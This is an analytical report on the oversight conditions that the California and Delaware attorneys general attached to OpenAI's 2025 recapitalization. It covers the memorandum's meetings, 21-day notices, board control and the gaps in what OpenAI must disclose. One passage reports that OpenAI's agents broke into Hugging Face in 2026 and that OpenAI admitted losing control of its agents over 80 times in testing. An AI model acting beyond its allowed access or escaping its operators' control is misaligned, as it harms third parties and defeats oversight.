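# The attorney-general conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as ongoing oversight

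## How OpenAI's restructuring came before two attorneys general

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), still controls the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC), a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. This transaction (the recapitalization) gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped claims.

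Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Neither did, and in return OpenAI made commitments (the conditions) about nonprofit control, safety decisions and future contact with the two offices. Jennings set out Delaware's conditions in a statement of no objection, and Bonta set out California's in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (the memorandum), dated October 27, 2025. Most of the conditions govern how OpenAI behaves after the deal, which raises the question of what sort of supervision the two states obtained.

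### Why a charity answers to an attorney general

American states give attorneys general the job of suing on behalf of charities' beneficiaries, who are usually too many and too scattered to bring a case themselves. Charities also have no shareholders, who in a company could sue directors they think have cheated them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. Because OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, the Delaware Department of Justice concluded in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that Attorney General Jennings's clients in this matter were "all of humanity".

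Jennings had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, and Bonta had it because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in California. The recitals of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cite the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, under which the attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets. The act also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that its nonprofit holds charitable assets there.

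Private challengers had a harder time. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued to stop the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case went on, but offered him an early trial. Musk also asked Bonta's office for relator status, which is permission to sue on the attorney general's behalf. The office refused. According to Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest. OpenAI's lawyers promptly notified the federal court of the refusal in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The two attorneys general therefore kept control of the public's claim on OpenAI's charitable assets.

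### From the first plan to the October 2025 agreements

By 2018 OpenAI's board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power its research needed. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, reports that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years before. In 2019 the board created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. The lawyers told Bonta that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of this structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a prompt change to it.

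Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of a planned conversion. Her office hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, and coordinated with Bonta's office. California had started earlier. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting a year and a half, which puts its start in the spring of 2024.

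In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to separate the business from the nonprofit, which would have lost its oversight of the for-profit's work. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers gave a similar but milder account, saying the board's decision followed, among other things, talks with both offices and consultation with civic leaders.

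In September 2025 the review widened beyond corporate structure. The two attorneys general met with OpenAI and wrote to its board about children's safety, citing news reports that linked chatbot conversations to recent suicides. According to Mondaq's summary of the letter, they reminded the board that the recapitalization was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety". The two offices treated the chatbot's conduct as relevant to the review because the company belongs to a charity whose purpose is to benefit the people using it. The memorandum includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

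OpenAI notified California of the final transaction on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office and OpenAI concluded the memorandum on October 27, and both attorneys general announced the next day that they would not oppose the deal.

### What the opponents wanted, and OpenAI's reply

A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on April 9, 2025, while OpenAI was still pursuing its December plan. They argued that all of the nonprofit's assets were subject to a charitable trust, which permanently bound them by law to the charity's purpose, and that OpenAI had let private parties profit from them. They compared the case to the conversion of nonprofit health providers into for-profit companies in the 1990s. The petitioners asked Bonta to block the restructuring in court, have the charitable assets properly valued, and hand them to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

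OpenAI answered on May 15, arguing mainly that no conversion was taking place because the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. On the trust claim, its lawyers argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets consisted mainly of its stake in the capped-profit company. They said the nonprofit had received that stake in 2019 in exchange for assets of equal value, based on an independent valuation, and that nobody had diverted it since. They also argued that employees' equity served the mission because OpenAI could not otherwise hire the people it needed. They cited Mozilla, where a nonprofit controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, as proof that the model is ordinary. They left the question of tax-exempt status to the federal tax authorities.

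The reply is stronger on the 2019 transfer than on the charge of "misconceptions". The petitioners were right that OpenAI planned at the time to end the nonprofit's control, as Jennings's office later confirmed. OpenAI abandoned that plan twenty-six days after the petition.

The reversal also did not satisfy critics who thought the nonprofit had no real control over the business. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to Bonta since January 2024. Its main evidence was that when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the board left. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the episode had strengthened the nonprofit, which gained five new independent directors and a tighter conflict-of-interest policy. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion, partly to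 make up for the end of the profit cap. The next day, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both offices to reject the plan and dissolve the nonprofit. Failing that, it wanted the payment to go to new, independent charities. It argued that the existing nonprofit was already subordinate to the business and would spend the money as the business's corporate foundation. It also doubted that $100 billion was enough, since OpenAI's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years, a rise it attributed largely to investors expecting the cap to go.

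The attorneys general gave neither side everything it wanted. They kept the nonprofit in charge, let OpenAI remove the profit cap, and left the new shares with the Foundation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned on the issue, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. That seems fair, because the December plan would have left the nonprofit with money but no control over the business, and it now has both, at least formally.

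### Owning shares and appointing directors

The Foundation holds about 26 percent of the PBC, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft, an early investor, holds 27 percent, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune. Those figures imply that the PBC is worth about $500 billion and the Foundation's stake about $130 billion, with roughly 47 percent left for employees and other investors.

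The Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors, although in an ordinary company other shareholders could outvote its 26 percent stake. It has this power because it holds a separate class of shares, Class N stock, with the sole right to appoint directors. Its ordinary shares determine how much money it receives. The Foundation would still choose the whole board if the PBC issued enough new shares to reduce its stake to 10 percent. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself, or create new stock with a vote on directors.

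The arrangement has weaknesses. California's memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, which would allow other shareholders to have a removal right too. The Foundation's board can also choose to give up the Class N stock. And the Foundation's directors are largely overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September 2026 that all of them except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the board of the PBC. By then the Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell stock to the public, so the gap between the Foundation's financial stake and its power to appoint directors had become more important.

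### A decision not to sue

Bonta said only that he would not oppose the restructuring, though some reports called the outcome an approval, including the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). He told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In the memorandum he agreed that he "shall not object", provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, nothing material changed, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. He reserved all of his rights in its last paragraph.

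Bonta and Jennings did not grant OpenAI a licence, so they have none to suspend if it misbehaves, as a licensing regulator would. They also did not certify that the transaction was lawful or wise. California does require its attorney general's consent when a nonprofit sells a hospital or other health facility, but OpenAI's lawyers specifically told Bonta that this statute did not apply to their client.

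His leverage, like Jennings's, came from the lawsuit he could have filed. Even a weak case might have delayed the recapitalization for months, and OpenAI had investors whose money depended on finishing it. It was unclear how strong such a case would be. The April petitioners had raised the question of how far California's authority extends over a Delaware corporation, since the state of incorporation generally governs a company's internal affairs. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, writing that it was "not profitably addressed" while the parties were cooperating, and no court ruled on it. Each side had something to lose from a ruling, which probably helps explain why they settled. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, said the company "made several changes" as a result of nearly a year of talks with the two offices.

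That leverage was greatest before the deal closed. Once investors hold their new shares, a suit to undo the transaction would upset many more people than a suit to delay it would have, and the attorneys general have to rely mainly on OpenAI's promises and their general powers over charities.

### What a compliance monitor is

When American prosecutors settle with a company they don't fully trust to keep its word, they sometimes require a compliance monitor, an outsider who checks for a set period whether the company is doing what it promised. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) is the US Justice Department's current guidance on choosing one. Galeotti wrote it as head of the department's Criminal Division, and it incorporates a 2008 memorandum by Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general. Five features of the role can be drawn from the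 two documents and applied to other arrangements: independence, access, reporting, duration, and a consequence for breach.

In Morford's text, as Compliance Week reproduced it, a monitor is not an employee or agent of the company or the government. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers, prosecutors interview them and recommend one, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve the choice. Candidates certify that they have no interest in the company and have not worked for it in the past two years. The company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Bloom, in *Building Trust From Day One*, called it unique that the monitor is independent of the company but paid by it. Under Galeotti's rules, the department caps the monitor's hourly rate and approves the budget.

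Galeotti was less explicit about access. He did not list the documents or employees a monitor may see, and he left the scope of the work to each settlement. But he did require a work plan and a cost estimate before each phase of review, and a monitor could hardly do the review without seeing the company's records and talking to its staff. Other arrangements can be judged by whether the overseer can examine records and question staff directly or depends on what the company chooses to present.

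The monitor reports its findings directly to the authority. According to Mondaq (2008), its main task is to evaluate whether the company has adopted and implemented an effective compliance program. Morford envisaged written reports to both the company and the government. Galeotti added a meeting between the company, monitor and prosecutors at least twice a year.

The settlement must state how long the monitorship lasts. A fixed term gives the company a date to work towards, and it also means the scrutiny will end on that date.

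A monitor has no power to punish anyone, so its findings carry weight only because the prosecutor can act if the company breaches its settlement. Galeotti's rules cover plea agreements, deferred prosecution agreements (in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises) and non-prosecution agreements (in which they hold off filing). A company that breaches either of the last two can face the prosecution it had avoided.

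The department now uses monitors sparingly. Galeotti told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's cost against its benefit and to do without one where another regulator can supervise the company well enough. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes a March 2026 policy under which companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully will not have to accept a monitor.

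None of the five features requires a crime, however, and state attorneys general have used monitors in civil cases for years. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Compliance Monitoring and State Attorney General Investigations* cites the for-profit school industry, where thirty-seven states joined forces in 2012 against abusive recruiting and false advertising, and several of the resulting settlements required monitoring. Jennings and Bonta thus had a familiar model when they met with OpenAI.

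## California's memorandum: reports, meetings and advance notice

Bonta's office gets most of its information about OpenAI under paragraphs 17 to 20 of the memorandum, which has 28 numbered paragraphs (California Attorney General, 2025). In those four paragraphs, OpenAI agreed to publish an annual report, meet with the office regularly, give 21 days' notice of certain major decisions, and pay for experts to examine those decisions. Bonta did not ask OpenAI to accept a monitor.

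### Meetings and an annual report

Under paragraph 18, members of the Mission and Strategy Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior members of the PBC must be available every quarter and "more frequently as needed". Before each meeting, OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda and make sure the office has "timely information" about OpenAI's operations and its progress towards its mission.

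The quarterly meetings are probably more useful to the state. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that attorneys general are the main regulators of nonprofits but not of public benefit corporations. Without the memorandum, Bonta would have had little basis for requiring meetings with the people who train and release OpenAI's models. Officials can also put a subject on the agenda in advance and expect OpenAI to send someone who knows about it.

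The wording is loose, though. OpenAI promised to make people available, but did not promise that they would answer every question or bring documents, and they do not speak under oath. A "senior member" of the PBC could be Sam Altman or a deputy in the legal department. The parties also left open who decides when an extra meeting is "needed" and how quickly information must arrive to be "timely". If they went to court over this, a judge might well side with the state, since quarterly meetings would be pointless if OpenAI could disclose nothing at them. But the attorney general's office would have to bring the case, and in the meantime it would know only what OpenAI chose to tell it.

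Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward its mission. This is the only one of these terms that gives the public anything. Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to report publicly, so the attorneys general obtained more than the law provides. But the memorandum does not specify the report's topics or format or require an outside auditor, and a company that has to "demonstrate" its own progress is unlikely to dwell on its failures.

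In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight things it wanted in the first report. It asked how OpenAI defines a "safety and security" decision, because the Foundation's powers over the business are strongest on those decisions. It also asked how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties. The OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. The coalition asked what OpenAI had done to prepare for this. The requests are sensible, but OpenAI could comply with paragraph 17 without answering any of them.

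### The 21-day notice

Under paragraph 19 the Foundation must write to the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the mission in the PBC's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

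In September 2025 OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state complicated the restructuring, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Executives Rattled by Campaigns to Derail For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI then promised in paragraph 1 of the memorandum to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. If the board decided that the mission required a move to Texas, for example, it could argue that these conditions allowed it. The advance notice would give Bonta three weeks to contest that argument.

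The duty to notify California applies only when the Foundation is about to consent to something, so it depends on which decisions need the Foundation's consent. Paragraph 7 lists those decisions, and its list differs from the one in paragraph 19.

| Decision | Does the PBC need the Foundation's written approval? | Must the Foundation give California 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or merger that changes control | Yes | Yes |
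| Change of mission | Yes | Yes |
| Charter amendment that weakens the Class N stock | Yes, if it hurts that stock disproportionately | Yes, if the loss of rights is material |
| New shares with a vote on directors | Yes, with some exceptions | Only if this changes control or weakens the Class N stock |
| Sale of material assets without a change of control | Yes | No |
| Change to the PBC's corporate governance guidelines | Yes | No |
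| Moving a headquarters out of California | Not listed | Yes |

The PBC could therefore sell a large part of its business, with the Foundation's approval, and California might first hear of it at the next quarterly meeting or in the news. The headquarters row has the opposite problem, because the Foundation must give notice before consenting to a move, but paragraph 7 does not give it a right to consent to one. The memorandum refers to fuller "definitive documents" that may resolve this. Even if they don't, a court would probably not excuse OpenAI from giving notice on that ground, because the parties plainly meant the state to hear about a move beforehand.

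OpenAI also accepted two smaller disclosure duties. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how many days. OpenAI must also promptly give his office the contract that grants the committee its approval right.

The 21 days run only from a complete notice. Paragraph 20 requires the Foundation to include all the material facts that the attorney general needs to evaluate the decision fully. If it omits any, the notice counts as incomplete and unfiled. The attorney general can also request further information about the decision and has a right to receive it promptly. The completeness rule protects the state because a Foundation that hid a material side agreement would risk finding out later that its notice had never counted and that it had consented in breach of the memorandum.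 But nobody has clear authority to decide whether a notice is complete. The parties set no procedure or deadline for rejecting one, and did not settle whether a request for more facts pauses the 21 days when the original notice was adequate.

Paragraph 20 also lets the attorney general hire experts or consultants at his sole discretion and charge the Foundation, a charity, rather than the PBC. The costs must be reasonable and directly tied to the review, and he agreed to try not to duplicate work. The funding could matter a good deal, since Delaware needed an investment bank to assess the recapitalization. But the right covers only transactions that require the 21-day notice, so Bonta could not use it to hire a security firm to examine how OpenAI tests its models.

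The paragraph requires the Foundation to cover the cost of "making the determination", but the memorandum gives the attorney general no determination to make. The phrase would suit a law that lets him approve or reject a deal, which he cannot do here.

### A sale of control, from notice to day 21

If another company offered to buy the PBC, the PBC could not sign a binding sale agreement without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation could not approve until 21 days after notifying California. The best feature of this arrangement is that Bonta's office would learn of the proposed sale before anyone signed the contract, while the terms could still change.

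The Foundation's notice reaches the office at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5. Notices that arrive after 5 p.m. count as filed on the next business day, so the filing date is Monday, March 8, and day 21 is Monday, March 29. The office hires a bank to value the offer and a law firm to work out what would happen to the Class N stock, and the Foundation pays both. On March 15 the state's lawyers learn that the buyer has promised jobs to several directors in a side letter the Foundation had not mentioned. They tell the Foundation that its notice is incomplete. The Foundation disagrees, but it sends the side letter on the morning of Thursday, March 18. If the state is right, the 21 days began on March 18 and end on April 8.

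On April 8 the Foundation may consent to the sale, whether or not the attorney general is satisfied. By then he may have persuaded OpenAI to change the terms or to wait, or he may have asked a court to block the sale under his general powers over charities. If he has done nothing, the sale can go ahead without his approval. The notice therefore gives him three weeks to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit, which is very little time for a company as large as OpenAI.

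### What OpenAI does not have to tell the state

The memorandum does not expressly require OpenAI to report safety incidents to California. If a model did serious harm the day after a quarterly meeting, almost three months could pass before the next one. The attorney general's office could ask for an extra meeting, but it would first have to know about the incident.

This gap became apparent within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and in November Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleged that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had otherwise provided little information, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office. Bonta wrote in the complaint that the true extent of the company's violations was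 unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested these claims. Still, Bonta was telling a court that he lacked the timely information about OpenAI's operations that the company had promised him a year earlier.

The memorandum also gives the state no general right to inspect OpenAI. The attorney general can demand facts about a decision that requires notice, but on other matters his staff have no right under the agreement to read OpenAI's files, test its models or question its employees. The Foundation has much better access. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee may attend the PBC's board meetings, and under paragraph 13 the PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and models it reasonably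 needs for its mission. Because the state supervises the Foundation, Bonta could get some of this information indirectly, but only if the Foundation asks for it and passes it on.

For anything more, the office has to use the ordinary legal powers it had before the deal. Bonta did so in autumn 2026, when he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that a court can enforce (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

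There is no outside monitor either. The experts in paragraph 20 come closest, because the state chooses them and the Foundation pays them, but their work covers a single transaction and ends with its review. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general not to rely on OpenAI's assurances of compliance. It hoped they would insist on written records, made at the time, of how the Safety and Security Committee reached important decisions such as the release of a model. Such records would be a real improvement, but the memorandum gives Bonta no right to them, so he would have to persuade OpenAI to hand them over or subpoena them.

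### An agreement with no end date

The memorandum took effect when both sides signed it and has no expiry date. Under paragraph 27, neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The attorney general entered into it on behalf of the people of California, so it should also outlast Bonta's time in office. OpenAI accepted a more open-ended commitment than a company under a monitor usually does, since a monitorship has a fixed term.

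The terms on control are less permanent. The Foundation keeps its power over the PBC's board (paragraph 2) and its approval rights (paragraph 7) only as long as it holds the Class N stock. If the Foundation's board gave up that stock, it would presumably have to notify California first, because surrendering the power to appoint directors looks like a change of control. The parties did not define that term in the memorandum, however. The Foundation's directors would also have to reconcile the decision with their duty to the mission, and the attorney general could challenge them if they failed to.

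Once the stock was gone, most of the notice duty would end too, because a Foundation without approval rights has little left to consent to. The annual reports and quarterly meetings might also be in doubt. The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the Foundation. The memorandum covers the PBC as a subsidiary of the Foundation, which can make the PBC keep these promises because it chooses the PBC's directors. A PBC that the Foundation no longer controlled could argue that it had never promised California anything. The state's lawyers could reply that the text describes several duties as the PBC's own, but making the PBC a party too would have been safer.

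### The first year

By early September 2026 the PBC had not published its first annual report, according to Not For Private Gain. The anniversary of the recapitalization fell on October 28, and it is not clear whether the PBC had published the report by then. The memorandum does not specify a date, so OpenAI might argue that "annually" gave it until the end of the calendar year.

Neither side has disclosed how often they met or what they discussed. The coalition also knew of no event that would have required a 21-day notice, and reported that the PBC had not amended its charter since the restructuring. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet used the notice procedure or the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

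The coalition rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It called OpenAI "compliant" on five and "potentially noncompliant" on three. On eight others, including the meetings and the advance notice, it wrote "presumed compliant", generally because it had found no public sign of a breach. That presumption is fair, but it is weak evidence of compliance. OpenAI gives this information to the attorney general in private, so an outsider could not tell whether the quarterly meetings were thorough or had taken place at all.

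OpenAI has since met one of the deadlines. Paragraph 14 gave it a year to find a second director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who would sit only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published around the deal's first anniversary, put the appointment about six weeks before the deadline, so its complaint that he arrived "at the last minute" is unfair. The review also objected, more reasonably, that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards, although the memorandum required only two to sit solely on the Foundation's.

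A stock-market listing may eventually make more of this public. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document that describes a company to American regulators and investors before it sells shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had disclosed no terms. The section on risks was still private in November, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, and Altman had ruled out a listing before 2027. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Until then, the public cannot see how OpenAI describes the memorandum to investors. Obvious risks to warn shareholders about would include a charity's power to appoint the whole board and the directors' duty to ignore profit on questions of safety.

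A listing would not by itself require notice to California, because selling ordinary shares does not change the Class N stock. OpenAI would have to notify Bonta only if the listing came with a change of control or another change in paragraph 19, such as a charter amendment that weakened the Class N stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a listing, and to publish any written approvals the Foundation gives for one.

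### "Full of holes"

When Bonta announced the deal, critics told CalMatters that it had many flaws. Most of their objections in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* concerned the independence of the overseers rather than what OpenAI has to disclose. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could serve on both boards, and said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Orson Aguilar, who runs the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, thought the business still influenced the nonprofit that was meant to oversee it. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits that wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. The coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after it moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

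Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told the same reporter that the Safety and Security Committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", but that the committee's value would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

The critics argued that the Foundation's directors were too conflicted to supervise the business. Bonta answered that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI" to make sure that it adhered to its charitable mission and protected Californians' safety. In effect, he said he would supervise the directors. This does not fully answer the objection, because to supervise them well he needs to know what they know, and the memorandum gives him no right to most of that information.

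The memorandum offers limited protection against conflicts of interest. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide this training alongside outside lawyers, so the company helps train the people who supervise it.

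Critics later gained more evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the memorandum OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Such a contract can be proper if the directors with stakes disclose them and leave the decision to others, but OpenAI did not have to notify California of it. OpenAI promised in paragraph 16 to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but the state has no specific right to see how the board applies them.

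Not For Private Gain, which had also opposed the restructuring, was more hopeful about the state's role. It thought the deal might bring more oversight in practice than the old structure had, because the attorneys general could now enforce specific promises as well as directors' general duties, and would meet with OpenAI on a schedule. The argument about specific promises is convincing, because anyone can see whether an annual report has appeared, while proving that a director was disloyal to a charity could take years. The argument about meetings is weaker, because OpenAI's people only have to be available for them each quarter, and an attorney general with other priorities could skip them.

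In May 2026 the other coalition, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), asked Bonta to reopen the deal. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the Foundation was keeping to the memorandum. Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's agreement. Proof of that would matter a great deal because Bonta had agreed not to object on the condition that he had received all the material facts. Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI that September, but it was about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

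## Delaware's statement of no objection

Kathy Jennings issued her statement of no objection on October 28, 2025, the day after California and OpenAI concluded the memorandum. Her statement is a weaker document than the memorandum, even though Delaware has a stronger legal claim than California to supervise OpenAI, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation.

### A statement rather than a contract

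The memorandum is a contract between the California Attorney General and OpenAI. Both sides signed it and agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute. Jennings less formally issued a statement that she would not object to the recapitalization. She did so after OpenAI had made certain commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice described as "a condition to issuing" the statement.

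People described the result loosely at the time. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) called it both a settlement and an agreement for OpenAI "to stay a nonprofit". Jennings had not sued OpenAI, so there was no lawsuit to settle, and OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit company since 2019. Not For Private Gain referred to both states' documents as memoranda of understanding. The summary published with 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with the litigator Tyler Whitmer, was more careful and used the word "binding" only for California's memorandum.

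If OpenAI breaks a promise, Bonta can ask a court to enforce a signed contract, while Jennings would first have to persuade a judge that her statement created obligations. She has a decent argument, because OpenAI made its commitments in return for her not suing, and an exchange of promises is the core of a contract. She could also argue that a breach frees her to bring the challenge she held back. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article published on the day of the announcement, reported that both attorneys general had made their non-objection depend on the conditions and had reserved the right to go to court.

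The form of Delaware's document hardly matters for some of the conditions, because OpenAI wrote them into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which directors have to follow whatever the status of Jennings's statement. These include the rights of the Class N stock and the mission-only rule, under which directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Promises that OpenAI did not put in the certificate, such as meeting with Jennings's staff, depend more on the statement's status.

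The OpenAI Charter is one of these. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times it was "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition also welcomed the concession, mainly for the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. But it pointed out that the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

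### The eight commitments beside California's terms

Jennings's office listed eight commitments in its press release, which summarizes a longer statement. The table compares that list with the memorandum.

| Commitment in Delaware's press release | Paragraph of California's memorandum | Delaware's version compared with California's |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation controls the PBC, has the sole power to appoint its directors, and can remove them | 2 | Same, except that California's version applies only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock |
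| The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation and uses the OpenAI Charter's principles to pursue it | 3 and 4 | Same mission; California also requires the PBC to publish the Charter |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | 8 | Same |
| The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can halt a release | 9 and 11 | Narrower: California also receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and advance notice of material changes to its authority |
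| The committee's chair stays off the PBC's board but may attend its meetings and receives its information | 10 | Same |
| The Foundation has access to the PBC's research, models and staff | 13 | Narrower: California's version makes the access free and lets the Foundation's board settle disagreements about it |
| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, do not sit on the PBC's board | 14 | Slightly easier to meet |
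| The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | 19 | Vaguer: California specifies 21 days and lists the decisions |

The seventh row depends on the word "current" in California's text, which requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board ("NFP" means the Foundation). Read literally, this meant that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat on the PBC's board. OpenAI instead appointed a newcomer, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. That plainly satisfies Delaware's version. Bonta could quibble that it doesn't satisfy California's, but he would have little reason to, since a newcomer is probably more independent than a director who had just left the PBC's board.

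In the first row, only the Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors is exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, misreads the Foundation's authority as exclusive for both appointment and removal.

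For now this is a remote threat. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of the shares, so if each share carries one vote, the owners of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to agree. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 10 percent, about three-quarters of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a director who expected to lose their seat for blocking a profitable product might hesitate to block it.

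### Does Delaware also get meetings, notice and its costs?

Going by the press release alone, Delaware was promised much less information than California. The only such promise is the advance notice in the last row of the table, for which the release gives no number of days. The release also mentions no regular meetings or reimbursement for experts.

The statement almost certainly goes further. Obsolete reported that the meetings and the 21-day notice applied to both offices. Not For Private Gain cited Delaware's statement by paragraph alongside California's memorandum, attributing the meetings to paragraph 16, the 21-day notice to paragraph 17 and the experts at OpenAI's expense to paragraph 18. It also found in the statement the annual public report, the independent majority on the PBC's board and the directors' annual training. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours much the same, but he helped write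 the coalition's analysis, so his account adds little independent support. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) is better confirmation, because it was based on an interview with Jennings. It reported that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's.

Delaware's wording may not match California's on every point. The memorandum's rule on incomplete notices, for example, appears next to a reference to California's regulations, so Jennings would have needed her own version. California also gets notice if either headquarters leaves the state, which has no obvious use for Delaware.

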